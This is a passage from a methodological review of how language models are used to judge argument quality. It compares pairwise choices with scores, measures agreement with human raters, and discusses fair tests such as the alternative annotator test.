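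The 35% probably includes some changes unrelated to assertiveness or flattery. A neutral rewrite might also have reversed some close decisions, but Tripathi and colleagues didn't test one. Low sensitivity can also look like robustness, because a judge that gives most answers the same score has few verdicts to reverse. In another test, both answers followed all of the prompt's formatting instructions, and the models gave them equal scores 85% to 93% of the time. When comparing the two answers, the models called a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although the prompt allowed ties.

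The scores were still sensitive to whether an answer was correct. Tripathi and colleagues also paired a correct answer with one that broke one or more of the instructions. Before any rewriting, pairwise choices and scores both usually identified the correct answer. When the faulty answer was rewritten to sound assertive, pairwise choices became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of scores hardly changed. This is better evidence than the 35%, because a computer program could check which answer was right.

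*The Coin Flip Judge?* helps explain how this can happen. Its models gave both answers about 9.3 out of 10, with an average difference of only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other. They still chose winners, but some of those choices were unstable. Yagubyan concludes that forced choices exaggerate differences that may not exist. This is a fair description of the questions where the verdict changed from run to run, but on many questions the verdict was almost always the same. Each answer had 50 scores, which typically varied by about 0.6 points between runs, so chance alone would usually move the difference between two averages by only about 0.12 points. Some stable choices may therefore reflect real differences that barely showed in the scores because most were near the top of the scale.

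### Newer tests of the two formats

Later studies disagree about whether choices or scores work better, partly because they use different judges. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o did slightly better with choices. On one benchmark, it identified the better answer 90.5% of the time with choices and 88.0% with scores. Smaller models often did better with scores. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, reached 79.3% with scores and 74.2% with choices.

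*To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) found the opposite for small models. The scores they gave to reasoning were close to random guesses, while their comparisons were much steadier. The study is weaker evidence about accuracy because its "correct" labels came from another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it measured the two formats in different ways.

Anand makes a stronger case for choices by estimating a reliability ceiling, the highest reliability one judge could reach in ranking AI systems with unlimited test questions. The ceiling is below 1 because more questions can't remove a judge's lasting preference for a particular system. It was 0.986 for choices and 0.60 to 0.79 for scores, but the panel that produced the scores included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one. With six current judges, the ceiling for scores rose to between 0.80 and 0.93, which removes most of the gap. Anand also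 raised one benchmark's ceiling from 0.62 to 0.80 while still using scores, by using the benchmark's original prompt, a ten-point scale and sample answers. These results are about ranking systems over many questions, so they don't show that a choice between two particular arguments is stable.

Alali and colleagues came closest to a fair test. They turned each model's scores into choices, as Benton and Gallacher did with exam marks, but counted equal scores as ties. Across all models and prompts, the converted scores and the models' direct choices did not differ significantly in how well they agreed with the experts. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the best model on coherence, κ was 0.35 with converted scores and 0.25 with direct choices.

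The experts had only scored replies one at a time, so Alali and colleagues derived the "correct" choices from those scores too. About half of the pairs of replies to the same post were ties, which puts direct choices at a disadvantage if models avoid calling ties, as they did in Tripathi and colleagues' tests. But the models that gave every reply a 1 had a κ of zero with converted scores, which lowered the average for scoring.

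### Why advice for people may not apply to models

Comparing arguments instead of scoring them separately helps people partly because it cancels differences in strictness between judges. If one model scores every argument with the same prompt, there are no such differences to cancel. A person's standards may also drift during a long session, while a model starts afresh with each prompt.

Models have a different problem with scores. They may give nearly every argument the same one. Asking a model to compare two arguments forces it to distinguish between them. Finer scores from people require a longer scale or more ratings. But a researcher who can see the probability a model assigns to each possible score can average the scores, weighted by those probabilities, and separate many tied arguments without any comparisons.

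Averaging also removes irrelevant preferences less well across runs of one model than across a crowd of people. If two arguments are about equally good, a choice between them depends mostly on the rater's reactions to other features, such as a confident tone. Some people in a crowd like a confident tone and others don't, so their reactions partly cancel. Fifty runs of one model mostly show the same preference, so it remains in the average, and the model's choice looks very reliable even though it is based on tone. Rerunning the original prompt would only reproduce the preference, so to detect it researchers have to change the tone and keep the reasoning the same, as Tripathi and colleagues did.

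## How closely language models agree with human raters

A model can give an argument the same score every time and still disagree with people. On debate speeches and short persuasive texts, some recent models agree with human raters about as well as people agree with each other. On other material, the agreement is weaker, or there is no figure for agreement between people to compare it with. In most of these tests, people agreed poorly with each other, which limits how closely any model could have matched them.

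### Choosing between debate posts

Ocampo and colleagues ran the broadest recent test on arguments. They gave twelve open models, mostly released in 2024, the 13,952 pairs in the Webis corpus, which crowd workers had already compared for logic, rhetoric (style) and dialectic (usefulness in a debate). For each quality, the models had to pick the stronger argument, answering only "A", "B" or "tie". The researchers then used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the answers into rankings and compared these with the crowd's.

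They tried three prompts. One contained only the question, one added three labelled pairs from the same topic, and one added definitions from the taxonomy of Wachsmuth and colleagues. They call the third "chain-of-thought", which usually means that a model writes out its reasoning before answering. But the models could only give a label, so the third prompt tests the effect of adding criteria, not of reasoning.

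The table shows results for eight of the models, averaged over the three dimensions. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Correlation with the crowd's ranking: question only | With examples | With criteria | Labels matching the crowd's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 52% to 53% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 49% to 51% |
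| Command-R-104B | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 46% to 47% |
| Olmo2-32B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 42% to 45% |
| Command-R-7B | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 40% to 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 45% to 50% |
| Llama-8B | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 37% to 47% |
| Mistral-22B | −0.09 | −0.05 | −0.07 | 42% to 43% |

Llama-70B did best when given examples. Its correlation with the crowd was 0.473 (Pearson), 0.477 (Spearman) and 0.327 (Kendall, which usually gives lower values for the same data). The Pearson correlation was nearly the same across the three dimensions, at 0.474 for logic, 0.476 for rhetoric and 0.469 for dialectic. Ocampo and colleagues conclude that no dimension was harder to judge than the others. The correlations could also be similar because the crowd and the model each judged all three dimensions from one general impression.

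Larger models usually did better, but no prompt was best for all of them. Adding examples to the prompt helped Llama-70B slightly but made Llama-8B worse. Adding criteria made Llama-8B's ranking almost unrelated to the crowd's.

The share of matching labels can mislead. When asked the plain question, Mistral-22B answered "B" for about 90% of pairs. Crowd workers chose B about 41% of the time, so the model matched 43% of their labels while providing almost no information about which arguments were better. According to Ocampo and colleagues, always giving the crowd's most common answer would match 47% of labels. Only 10 of the 36 combinations of model and prompt did better.

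### What the published κ means

Ocampo and colleagues report a κ of 0.493 between Llama-70B and the crowd and call it moderate, but this can't be Cohen's κ as usually defined. The model matches the crowd on 52.9% of labels, so a κ of 0.493 would imply chance agreement of only about 7%. With this crowd's labels, chance agreement can't be lower than about 16%, which is the figure for a model that calls every pair a tie. On the published scale, random answers also get 0.286 and a single repeated answer gets about 0.43, when both should get roughly 0. The published label frequencies give Llama-70B a chance agreement of about 42% and a κ of about 0.19.

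Ties explain part of the disagreement. Crowd workers called 14% to 18% of pairs a tie, depending on the question, while Llama-70B with examples did so for at most 4%. When the worker picked a winner, Llama-70B picked the same one about 61% to 63% of the time.

Neither the published κ nor the corrected one shows whether Llama-70B is below human level, because only one crowd worker answered each question about a pair. The model would be nearly as good as a person if a second worker agreed with the first on 55% of pairs, but far behind if they agreed on 70%. The corpus therefore can't support Ocampo and colleagues' claim that language models don't yet reach human-level performance.

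The rankings are a little more informative, because the crowd's scores seem to have a reliability of at least about 0.63. At that level, removing the noise from the crowd's scores would raise Llama-70B's correlation from 0.47 to about 0.60 at most, so noise can't explain all of the disagreement.

Length may explain some of the rest. Text length correlated with the crowd's scores at 0.63 to 0.65, so ranking the arguments by length would have matched the crowd better than the best of the twelve models did. If the crowd rewarded length for its own sake, a model that ignored length would agree with the crowd less but judge the arguments better.

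The models also agreed with each other more than with people. The rankings from Qwen2.5-72B with the plain question and Llama-70B with examples correlated at 0.83, but neither correlated with the crowd's at more than 0.48. Model rankings probably contain less noise than the crowd's, but even when corrected for noise, the correlation with the crowd's rankings is 0.60, well below 0.83. The two models seem to share a standard that differs from the crowd's.

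A different group of people might have agreed with the models more. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* reports that one model's scores for 1,600 summaries correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the scores of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowd workers. The crowd workers' average was reliable, and making the model 64 times larger didn't close the gap.

### Were the repeat runs independent?

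Ocampo and colleagues ran each prompt three times at a temperature of 1 and used the majority answer. Mistral-22B gave the same answer in all three runs for only 35% of pairs. It gave two different answers for another 57% and all three possible answers for 7.75%. Its α between runs was 0.11 to 0.16, depending on the prompt. Ocampo and colleagues describe the models as stable, with at most 7.75% of cases getting different labels, but that figure leaves out the pairs that got two different answers.

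At the other extreme, α was 0.93 to 1.00 for Llama-70B, and several small models gave identical answers in all three runs for all 13,952 pairs. This is suspicious at a temperature of 1, because even a model that assigned 95% probability to each answer would sometimes give a different one. Olmo2-32B's results are odder still. With examples, 81% of its answers were the same in all three runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points across the three dimensions. Those figures imply that its answers matched across runs for every pair on two dimensions, but for only 43% of pairs on the third. A fixed random seed in some of the runs would explain this better than real differences in the model's confidence. The high values of α are therefore weak evidence of stability.

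### Persuasive and legal arguments

When several people judge each pair of arguments, a model's agreement with them can be compared with their agreement with each other. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people and a language model chose the more persuasive argument in each pair. Two people agreed on 56.0% of pairs (α = 0.118), while the model agreed with the majority of people on 72.0%.

These two percentages aren't directly comparable, because a majority verdict is less noisy than one person's choice. If two people agree 56% of the time, a typical person should match the majority of a large crowd between 56% and 67% of the time. The model still did better than that, but its real lead is probably smaller than 16 points. In a fairer test, the researchers left out one person at a time and compared that person and the model with the remaining people. In 84.1% of comparisons, the model agreed with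 the remaining people at least as often as the excluded person did.

The model's choices also correlated at 0.49 with the share of people who preferred an argument, and at 0.66 when the two arguments differed greatly in quality. People and models may therefore agree fairly well on clear cases even if they disagree on many close ones.

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments written by language models and chose the argument in each pair that was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs. Coin tosses would have produced agreement on about 90, so the difference could easily be luck.

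Both graduates still preferred the arguments by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 overall, though the preference was statistically significant for only one of them. GPT-5.1 was also the most successful at persuading the language-model judges. So people and models can agree on which system argues best even when two people barely agree on individual pairs of arguments. The study concludes that the model judges responded to some features that the graduates didn't consider important.

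Raina and colleagues found a similar split in their study of GPT-5.4's reasoning about freedom of expression. Three model judges ranked the three sets of instructions in the same order, although some gave higher scores than others. The judges' scores followed a shared pattern more closely than they followed the average of the three law students' scores. Raina and colleagues warn against simply replacing human raters with a model. However, their data are a weak basis for a general conclusion, because the students' scores barely agreed with one another (α = 0.09) and no judge could have followed such noisy scores closely.

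### Scoring debate speeches

Debate speeches are a better test because more people rated each one. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 models with human raters on 631 opening speeches averaging 614 words. Expert debaters gave 152 of them. The rest came from automatic systems, including GPT-2 (a small language model from 2019), Project Debater (IBM's debating system) and programs that strung together arguments written by people. Fifteen experienced raters scored each speech from 1 to 5 on how much they agreed that it was "a good opening speech" for its side.

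Sternlicht and colleagues tested models including several sizes of Llama and Qwen, as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They gave each model nearly the same instructions as the human raters and measured agreement in two ways.

Sternlicht and colleagues calculated weighted κ for each pair of people who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches. They then replaced each person in turn with a model and recalculated κ on the same speeches. Some models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and Qwen-72B did slightly better. Surprisingly, Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B agreed with people more than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o is a much stronger model. They warn that the number of speeches per pair was small, so some of these differences may be noise.

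The second measure was Kendall's τ between a model's scores and the average of the fifteen human scores, calculated over all the speeches. Larger models did better more consistently on this measure than on the first, and the strongest had a τ above 0.5. There were still exceptions, such as o3, which did worse than several less advanced models.

Part of this agreement may have been easy to achieve because the speeches came from such different sources. A model that could only distinguish an expert's speech from one by GPT-2 would order many pairs correctly, even if it could not judge which of two experts had argued better.

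Two attempts to improve the scores had small effects. Asking for a short justification slightly helped most of the larger models but hurt some of the smaller ones, perhaps because these more often failed to give a score in the required format. Combining three weak models raised their τ by about 5 points, but combining the strong models didn't help, possibly because they make similar errors.

### The right order with the wrong scores

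Some models did well on one measure and worse on the other. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher κ than Llama-3.1-70B but a lower τ. This can happen because κ depends on the scores themselves, while τ depends only on their order.

Suppose a person gives a third of the speeches a 3, a third a 4 and a third a 5. A strict model scores every speech two points lower, so its scores are 1, 2 and 3. It ranks the speeches in the same order as the person, so τ is 1. But its scores always differ from the person's by two points, which is also the average difference expected if the scores were paired at random, so κ with linear weights is 0.

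A second model gives 3s, 4s and 5s as often as the person does, but its score differs from the person's on 40% of speeches, with the errors spread evenly over the other scores. Its κ is 0.40 and its τ is 0.37. The second model is the better judge by κ, but the first is better by τ. The first is more useful for ranking speeches, or when its scores can be corrected by adding two points. The second is more useful only when the raw scores need to be close to a person's.

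The stronger models in the study ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, especially to machine-generated speeches. Qwen-72B gave the expert debaters an average of about 4, as people did, but it gave GPT-2's speeches about 1.5, almost two points below the human average. The gap was smaller for speeches that a program had assembled from human arguments. Adding a constant to the model's scores wouldn't correct this, because it was stricter only with some sources.

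Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that strong models exaggerate the differences between good and bad speeches, and that averaging fifteen people's ratings smooths out extreme scores. Averaging would make the human scores of individual speeches less extreme, but it can't explain the two-point gap, because it doesn't change the average score across all of GPT-2's speeches.

The human scores may also be too generous. GPT-2 could produce fluent sentences, but its arguments were often poor, and a rater who reads quickly might give such a speech a 3. The study has no independent measure of quality, so it can't show whether people were too lenient or Qwen-72B was too harsh. If someone used the scores to filter speeches with a cut-off of 3, the average GPT-2 speech would pass with the human scores but fall well below the cut-off with Qwen-72B's.

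### Speeches by GPT-4.1

Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches, two on each of the 76 topics, and had the best judge from each of five model families score them. All five judges gave GPT-4.1's speeches higher average scores than the expert debaters' speeches.

Sternlicht and colleagues infer from the language-model judges' scores that modern models may be better than human experts at writing arguments. That may well be true, but the scores are weak evidence for it because no people rated the new speeches. The researchers had checked the judges against people only on human speeches and on the mostly clumsy output of older systems. A judge that is good at spotting GPT-2's failures can still overrate polished text.

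The format also favoured GPT-4.1. The experts' speeches were transcripts of recordings, while GPT-4.1 wrote tidy paragraphs with an opening, three arguments and a summary. When explaining its scores, one of the judges praised GPT-4.1's speeches for being clear and coherent more often than any others. Sternlicht and colleagues acknowledge that style may have influenced the results, and that judges from the GPT-4.1 family may favour their own text. Claude 3.7 and Llama-3.3-70B also preferred GPT-4.1's speeches, and self-preference is a less likely explanation for their scores. A fairer test would be to edit the transcripts into written form and then ask people to rate both sets.

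### Student essays

Models have done less well at grading parts of student essays. *Argument Mining in Education*, by Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, used 419 essays by American students aged about 11 to 18. Expert raters had divided the essays into 3,711 segments, such as claims, evidence and rebuttals, and labelled each one ineffective, adequate or effective.

| Model | Accuracy | Average F1 over the three labels |
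|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no examples | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o mini, twelve examples | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the essays | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o mini, trained on the essays | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Longformer, trained on the essays | 0.69 | 0.51 |

Between 56% and 60% of the segments were adequate, so labeling every segment adequate would have been about as accurate as the best prompted model. But that method would have had a much lower F1 because it would have missed every effective and ineffective segment. GPT-4o mini could distinguish the three levels to some extent, but it also mislabeled many adequate segments as effective or ineffective.

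The prompt may have been partly to blame, because it told the model to act as "a very strict AI evaluator" and named the three labels without saying what made a segment effective. The human labels were also doubtful. Favero and colleagues say they found poor quality in the annotations and plan to improve them. This could explain why even the models trained on thousands of these labels got about a third or more of the test segments wrong. Longformer, an older and smaller type of model, had the highest accuracy, but its F1 was no better than the trained Llama's, which suggests that its advantage in accuracy came mainly from predicting the most common label.

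### What earlier models could do

Early tests gave sharply conflicting results on whether language models could judge arguments. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Interaction for Argument Post Quality Assessment*, tested two GPT-3.5 models on IBM's corpus of 30,497 short arguments scored by crowd workers. They gave each model between 3 and 30 scored examples and asked it to score new arguments. The best correlation with the workers' scores was 0.19, slightly lower than the 0.21 for argument length. A version of RoBERTa, a much smaller language model, reached 0.56 after training on about 21,000 of the workers' scores. Because these scores are noisy, even a perfect predictor of the workers' average opinion would have reached only about 0.77.

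The GPT-3.5 models also had to choose the better of two arguments. The table shows how often they and the trained RoBERTa models chose the argument with the higher crowd score.

| Difference between the crowd's scores | GPT-3.5 models | Trained RoBERTa models |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.25 | 48% to 54% | 63% to 65% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 52% to 67% | 76% to 78% |
| Over 0.5 | 68% to 78% | 88% to 90% |

When the two scores were close, the GPT-3.5 models did about as well as chance. But the labels for these pairs are themselves unreliable. When Gretz and colleagues asked new workers about such pairs, the workers preferred the argument with the higher score only 66% of the time. The trained models were therefore about as accurate as the labels allowed. They had also learned from this crowd's own scores, so their lead shows that they could predict the crowd's taste, but not necessarily that they judged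 arguments better.

Adding examples usually made the GPT-3.5 models worse. With 20 or 30 examples, they tended to repeat scores and text from the prompt. Llama-70B's correlation of 0.47 on the Webis corpus suggests that later models need far less help, but the two corpora and their crowd raters differ too much for this comparison to measure the progress.

In *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) asked models which side had argued more convincingly in 833 political debates from debate.org, with a tie as a third option. GPT-4 matched the verdict of most voters in 60.5% of debates, about as often as an individual voter did (60.7%). GPT-3.5 matched it in 42.7% and Llama 2 in 24.9%, which is worse than guessing.

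Rescala and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 performed about as well as people, but it may have done slightly better, for two reasons. First, they describe the human figure in one place as agreement with the majority and in another as agreement with the remaining votes. If each voter's own vote counted towards the majority, the figure is too high, since debates had fewer than six votes on average. Second, they cut the last rounds from long debates to fit the models' limits, so GPT-4 sometimes had less of the debate to judge from than the voters did.

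But matching these voters isn't good evidence of judging arguments well. Shared ideology predicted 80% of votes in Durmus and Cardie's study of the same site, and GPT-4 saw only the text in this test. In a separate task, GPT-4 was told a voter's background and asked which side that person would agree with after the debate. It was right 44.4% of the time, compared with 39.9% for crowd workers and 33.3% for guessing. Neither people nor models predicted voters' views well, since even combining several models' predictions raised accuracy only to 46.9%.

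### Would better instructions help?

In their 2024 position paper, Wachsmuth and colleagues argue that language models can make the assessment of argument quality much more reliable if researchers instruct them properly. A model's training data probably includes a great deal about logic, rhetoric and different audiences, but a prompt that asks only for a score doesn't specify which of these matter for the rating.

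Wachsmuth and colleagues give the example of a claim from a debate about censoring *Huckleberry Finn*, that Mark Twain captured the essence of everyday American English in the Midwest. People with low literacy may not understand what "everyday midwest American English" means, and someone trying to settle the dispute may object that the claim proposes no alternative to censorship. Wachsmuth and colleagues suggest telling the model to rate the claim "from the perspective of deliberation" for a person of low literacy. Two raters given these instructions would at least be judging the claim on the same basis.

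Wachsmuth and colleagues want researchers to do more than write better prompts. They propose collecting many instructions based on theories of argument, audiences and existing datasets, training a general model to follow them, and only then adapting the prompt to a particular task. They acknowledge that experiments must still show whether this works, and that special training might be no better than general training.

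None of the tests above tried that plan, so their mixed results don't refute it. Ocampo and colleagues came closest, with a prompt whose criteria used definitions from the same taxonomy. The prompt raised Llama-70B's correlation with the crowd only from 0.44 to 0.47 and lowered Qwen2.5-72B's from 0.46 to 0.44. Favero and colleagues trained models on labelled essays instead of theory, which raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy by two points.

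These results count against the hope that definitions in a prompt are enough. They are less informative about whether the models understood the theory, because the crowd workers hadn't studied it either. If the workers preferred longer arguments, a model that learned to apply the definition of cogency correctly might agree with them less than before. The proposal needs a test in which people and models get the same instructions, including the dimension to judge and the audience to imagine. Researchers would have to compare the specially trained model with the original and have several people rate every argument to measure how much the instructions help people agree.

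## What it takes to show that a model matches or exceeds human raters

Researchers need several people's ratings of each argument to test whether a model judges arguments as well as people do. They can then compare how closely the model agrees with people to how closely people agree with each other. The most common error is to compare the model's ratings with the average of several people's ratings, but each person's ratings only with another individual's. An average is less noisy than one person's ratings, so the model can show higher agreement than people do without judging arguments any better.

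Most of the evidence on how to compare models with human raters comes from texts other than arguments, such as chatbot answers, news summaries and code. The exceptions are a test on ratings of persuasiveness and a study of how people and models mark the parts of arguments.

### The advantage of comparing with an average

Suppose a model's scores have an average correlation of $r_{mh}$ with one person's scores, and two people's scores have an average correlation of $r_{hh}$. If everyone's scores are about equally spread out, the model's correlation with the average of $k$ people is

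$$r_{m,\text{avg}} = r_{mh}\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r_{hh}}}$$

The model's covariance with the average rating is the same as with a typical individual's ratings. But individual errors partly cancel in the average, which reduces its variance to $(1+(k-1)r_{hh})/k$ of one person's. The correlation is higher because the same covariance is divided by a smaller standard deviation. The Spearman-Brown formula follows from the same reasoning.

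*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with people who had rated chatbot answers in eight Indian languages. Three people had rated each of 1,182 answers about health, finance and everyday life. For ratings of whether an answer did what the question required, the average correlation was 0.418 between a model and a person and 0.474 between two people, so the models agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. But the formula gives a model's correlation with the average of all three people as 0.418 × √(3/(1 + 2 × 0.474)), or 0.519. Comparing this with 0.474 would make the models appear to have beaten people.

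The error is worse when human ratings are noisier. In IBM's larger corpus, two crowd workers' votes correlate at only about 0.13. A model that correlated at 0.06 with individual workers would match that figure when compared with the combined score of ten workers. Argument length correlates with the combined score at 0.21, so by this standard a program that only counted characters would exceed human performance.

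### Holding out one person

A fair test compares the model and a human rater against the same target. Researchers set one rater aside, average the others' ratings, and measure how closely the model and the set-aside rater each match that average. They repeat this for each rater.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared the models and one person with the average of two other people. The models' correlation with that average was about 0.49, and the person's was 0.55. (These correlations are the cosines of the angles they report.) People lead by the same proportion as in one-to-one comparisons. In IBM's corpus, one worker should correlate at about 0.27 with the average of the other nine, which is a stronger correlation than length has.

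Another fair method avoids averages by replacing one human rater at a time with a model, as Sternlicht and colleagues did with raters of debate speeches.

### Models that agree with each other but not with people

Mukherjee and colleagues measured three kinds of agreement on each question, always between individuals.

| Question | Two people | Two models | A model and a person | Model–person as a share of person–person |
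|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the answer do what was asked? | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 | 88% |
| Is the language acceptable? | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Does it contain hallucinations (made-up information)? | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 66% |

On the last two questions, models agreed with each other about as much as people did, but they agreed much less with people. Noise can't explain this difference. If people and models measured the same thing with independent errors, a model and a person should correlate at about √(0.357 × 0.356), or 0.36, on acceptable language, but the actual correlation was 0.21. Dividing the actual correlation by the expected one gives an estimate of 0.58 for the correlation between what the models share and what the people share. The same calculation gives 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.83 for doing what was asked.

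Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that models come close to people on questions with a checkable answer and fall well short on subjective ones. That is plausible, but they had only one checkable question, and it's odd to class hallucinations as subjective when many invented facts are easy to look up. The gap between model–model and model–person agreement also varied by language (0.227 in Bengali, almost zero in Telugu), so the percentages may not carry over to arguments in English.

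### Why a panel of models may not help

Averaging several models reduces the errors that each makes independently, but not the preferences they share. One model's ratings had a correlation with the average of two people's ratings of 0.25 for acceptable language and 0.29 for hallucinations. Averaging all five models raised these correlations to 0.38 and 0.41, still slightly below one person's 0.43 and 0.44.

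On the checkable question, averaging two models was enough to beat one person, with a correlation of 0.57 against 0.55. But this makes the averaging error in reverse, because it compares an average of several models with a single human. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of two people would correlate at 0.64 with the average of two others, about the same as the 0.63 for all five models.

Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that no number of similar models would reach one person's level on the two subjective questions. This is doubtful, because they assume that each added model contributes a constant fraction of the previous model's gain. The averaging formula implies that the gains shrink more slowly, but that it would still take about ten such models to match one person on hallucinations.

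Choosing models from different developers doesn't guarantee that they have different preferences. In a second set of answers, about health, the three pairs of models that scored most alike each consisted of models from different developers.

Models also agree with each other about arguments more than people do. In the tests by Ocampo and colleagues, two models' rankings of debate posts correlated much more with each other than with the crowd's. Lindahl (2025), in *LLMs as annotators of argumentation*, asked people, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find arguments in Swedish texts and label their parts, but not to rate their quality. In 30 newspaper editorials, agreement on which words were part of an argument had an α of 0.15 between two people and 0.26 between the two models. For argumentative passages in online forum threads, α was 0.39 among eight people and 0.43 between the models.

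The models' agreement with each other is weak evidence of how well either one matches people. Because α is roughly the average agreement over all pairs of raters, we can use Lindahl's figures for mixed groups of people and models to estimate how well each model agreed with a person. For the editorials, the estimate is about 0.17 for Claude, slightly above the 0.15 between two people, but close to zero for GPT-4o. For the forum threads, it is about 0.39 for Claude and 0.30 for GPT-4o. So in a fair comparison, Claude matched people and GPT-4o did not. This may be partly because GPT-4o marked only 34% of the words in the editorials, while the two people marked about 60%.

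### The alternative annotator test

A held-out comparison still leaves open how close is close enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned it into a statistical test with a yes/no answer. It needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

1. Set aside one person. For each item, measure how close the model's label is to the remaining people's labels, and how close the set-aside person's label is.
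2. Calculate the share of items on which the model was at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person was at least as close as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts, because replacing an expert saves more money and effort.
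4. Repeat this for every person, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Whether a model passes can depend on the allowance, ε. Suppose a model is compared with each of three people on 100 arguments. In each comparison, the model is at least as close on 70 arguments and the person is at least as close on 75. The model did slightly worse, but it passes with an allowance of 0.2 and fails with an allowance of 0.1. Passing therefore means the model is good enough for its price. Calderon and colleagues recommend setting ε to 0 when the question is whether a model outperforms people.

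The test can also reward a model for giving middle scores. Three experts gave the bottle text a 3, a 1 and a 2 for effectiveness. Suppose a model gives it a 2. If either of the first two experts is set aside, the model is closer to the remaining scores than that expert is. If the third is set aside, the model and the expert tie. A model that gave every text a 2, regardless of its content, would do just as well on this one.

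In one set of news summaries, people gave 89% the top score for consistency. A small model called Mistral-7B also gave mostly top scores, so it ranked first of six models on the test's measure of how often a model does at least as well as a person, even though its scores correlated with people's at only 0.12. When most labels are the same, Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels.

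At least one of the six models tested, which included GPT-4o, passed on nine of ten datasets when given a suitable prompt. None of the datasets were about argument quality.

### A test on persuasiveness

The alternative annotator test requires the same people to label many of the same items, which rarely happens in crowdsourcing. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and compares agreement (α) before and after, repeating this over many random samples of the items. The model passes if any drop in α is reliably no more than a tenth of the gap between the human α and 1.

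One of their 20 datasets consists of arguments that people rated for persuasiveness on a seven-point scale. The human α was 0.31, so α had to stay above about 0.24 when a model replaced one of the people, and it didn't for any of the eleven models. It fell to 0.15 with GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.06 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and even with the best two models, both much smaller, it was only 0.18. Each mixed panel has two people and one model, so one of its three pairs of labels is still entirely human. The 0.15 therefore implies an α of only about 0.07 between GPT-5.6 Terra and a person.

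This seems to contradict *STATe-of-Thoughts*, in which a model picked the more persuasive of two arguments at least as well as a typical person. Both results could be right, since a model that scores strictly can lower α even if it ranks the arguments sensibly. Knowing how well the models ranked the arguments would help settle the question, but Omar and colleagues don't report this.

Across all datasets, models passed in 35% of cases with one standard prompt and in 47% with whichever prompt worked best for each model. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because testing a model with several prompts gives it more chances to pass by luck.

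The test is uninformative when people barely agree, because the allowance is then so large that even random labels can pass. In simulations this happened when the human α was below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when α is at least 0.2. That would rule out the Dagstuhl crowd ratings (0.14 for overall quality) but not the experts' (0.44). The students' ratings, at 0.23, would barely qualify.

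### Items that people dispute

Models sometimes seem to outperform people on the items that people agree on least. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) checked whether such leads are real. They used ratings of code summaries, programmers' descriptions of code changes, and code readability, rather than ratings of arguments. They grouped the items by how much people agreed and compared the models with a held-out human rater in each group.

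On the code summaries that all three people scored differently for content, agreement between people was about zero, while GPT-4-turbo's α with the median human score was 0.41 to 0.45. Then He and colleagues put a person in the model's place by setting one rater aside, selecting the summaries on which the other two disagreed, and comparing the set-aside rater with those two. This rater also seemed to beat the other two, by 0.48 for Java code and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30.

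The lead comes from how the items are selected. An item can end up in the disputed group because one rater misread it or made a slip. Selecting such items guarantees that the original raters disagree with each other, but it has no such effect on anyone else's ratings. On unanimous items, the bias favors the original raters. Their α is 1.00 by definition, and any other rater, human or model, will almost certainly score lower.

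Using one group of people to select the items and another to judge them solves this problem. Six people had rated how well each programmer's message explained the reason for a change. On the disputed messages, GPT-4's agreement (α) with the median human rating was 0.63, compared with 0.40 among the people. Comparing GPT-4 with a held-out person cut its lead from 0.23 to 0.06, and using separate groups cut it to 0.03.

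Newer models didn't do consistently better. On every question, over all items, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 agreed with the median less than a held-out person did. He and colleagues reused prompts that earlier researchers had chosen for older models, so these results may understate what the newer ones can do. Two systems that combine several model judgments did better than a held-out person on readability (α of 0.52 and 0.46, against 0.40), but these differences could be due to chance.

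### Which people the model has to match

Even a fair comparison measures a model against only one group of people. The news summaries in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* are an extreme case, because the same model agreed fairly well with the experts and hardly at all with the crowd workers. The experts predicted the crowd's scores no better than the model did. Their average scores correlated with the crowd's at only 0.01 to 0.07, while one crowd worker's scores correlated with the average of the other four at 0.61 to 0.63.

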